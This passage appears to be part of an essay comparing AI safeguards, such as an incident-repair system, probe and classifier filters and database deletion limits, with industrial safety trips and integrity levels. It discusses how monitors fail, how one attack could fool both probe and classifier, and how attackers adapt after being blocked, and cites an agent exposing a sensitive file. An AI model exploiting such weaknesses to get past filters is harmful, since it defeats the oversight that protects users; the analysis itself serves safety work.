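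*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that tries to limit the damage after an agent makes a mistake. After a tool call, the system checks for incidents, such as a sensitive file copied into an unprotected folder. In that case, the agent deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed and ends the original task. In tests on three kinds of agent, the system detected over 90% of incidents and repaired more than 95% of those it handled. But the agent does the checking and the repairs, so whatever caused its mistake could also affect its response.

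### An independent sensor

Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores from the probe in their filter correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well. The probe provides some of the independence that a separate transmitter gives a plant's trip. But the probe and the classifier learned from similar examples and judge the same conversation, so a single well-designed attack could mislead both.

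The simulator in SiLR is closer to an independent sensor because it checks the state of the grid and never reads the language model's prompt. Similarly, a counter in the database could suspend the records agent's account after 50 deletions in an hour, whatever the model had read or written. For a harmful answer, the only thing to measure is the text, which a classifier has to interpret.

### Demands that learn from failure

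A language-model service's filter can face far more demands than a plant's safety trip. If the service handles 10 million requests a day and 10 in every million are harmful, the filter faces 100 demands a day. If it misses 1.4% of them, about 500 harmful answers get through each year. A trip with the same probability of failure, facing one demand a year, would fail about once in 70 years.

A miss rate of 1.4% falls within safety integrity level 1 for a function that a plant rarely needs. For a function it needs often, level 1 allows at most 10 dangerous failures per million hours, but this filter would have about 58,000. Most of those failures would do much less damage than a burst vessel, so the comparison shows the effect of volume and doesn't measure the risk.

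The larger difference is that people can choose the demands on a filter. An attacker can try a different method after being blocked, whereas a blocked cooling line doesn't adapt after a trip has worked. Once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it, and the filter may then fail on almost every request that uses it. An average miss rate from past attacks can't predict such a failure.

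Developers can repair the filter after they discover a way around it. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocked one known technique in over 99% of cases. This is similar to repairing a safety trip after a failed test, but the figure applies only to that technique.

Plant engineers can also estimate a transmitter's failure rate from years of records on the same transmitter model. By contrast, Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations, but can release Fable 5.2 to everyone because it has stronger safeguards. Those safeguards have been in use with this model for less than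 a month.
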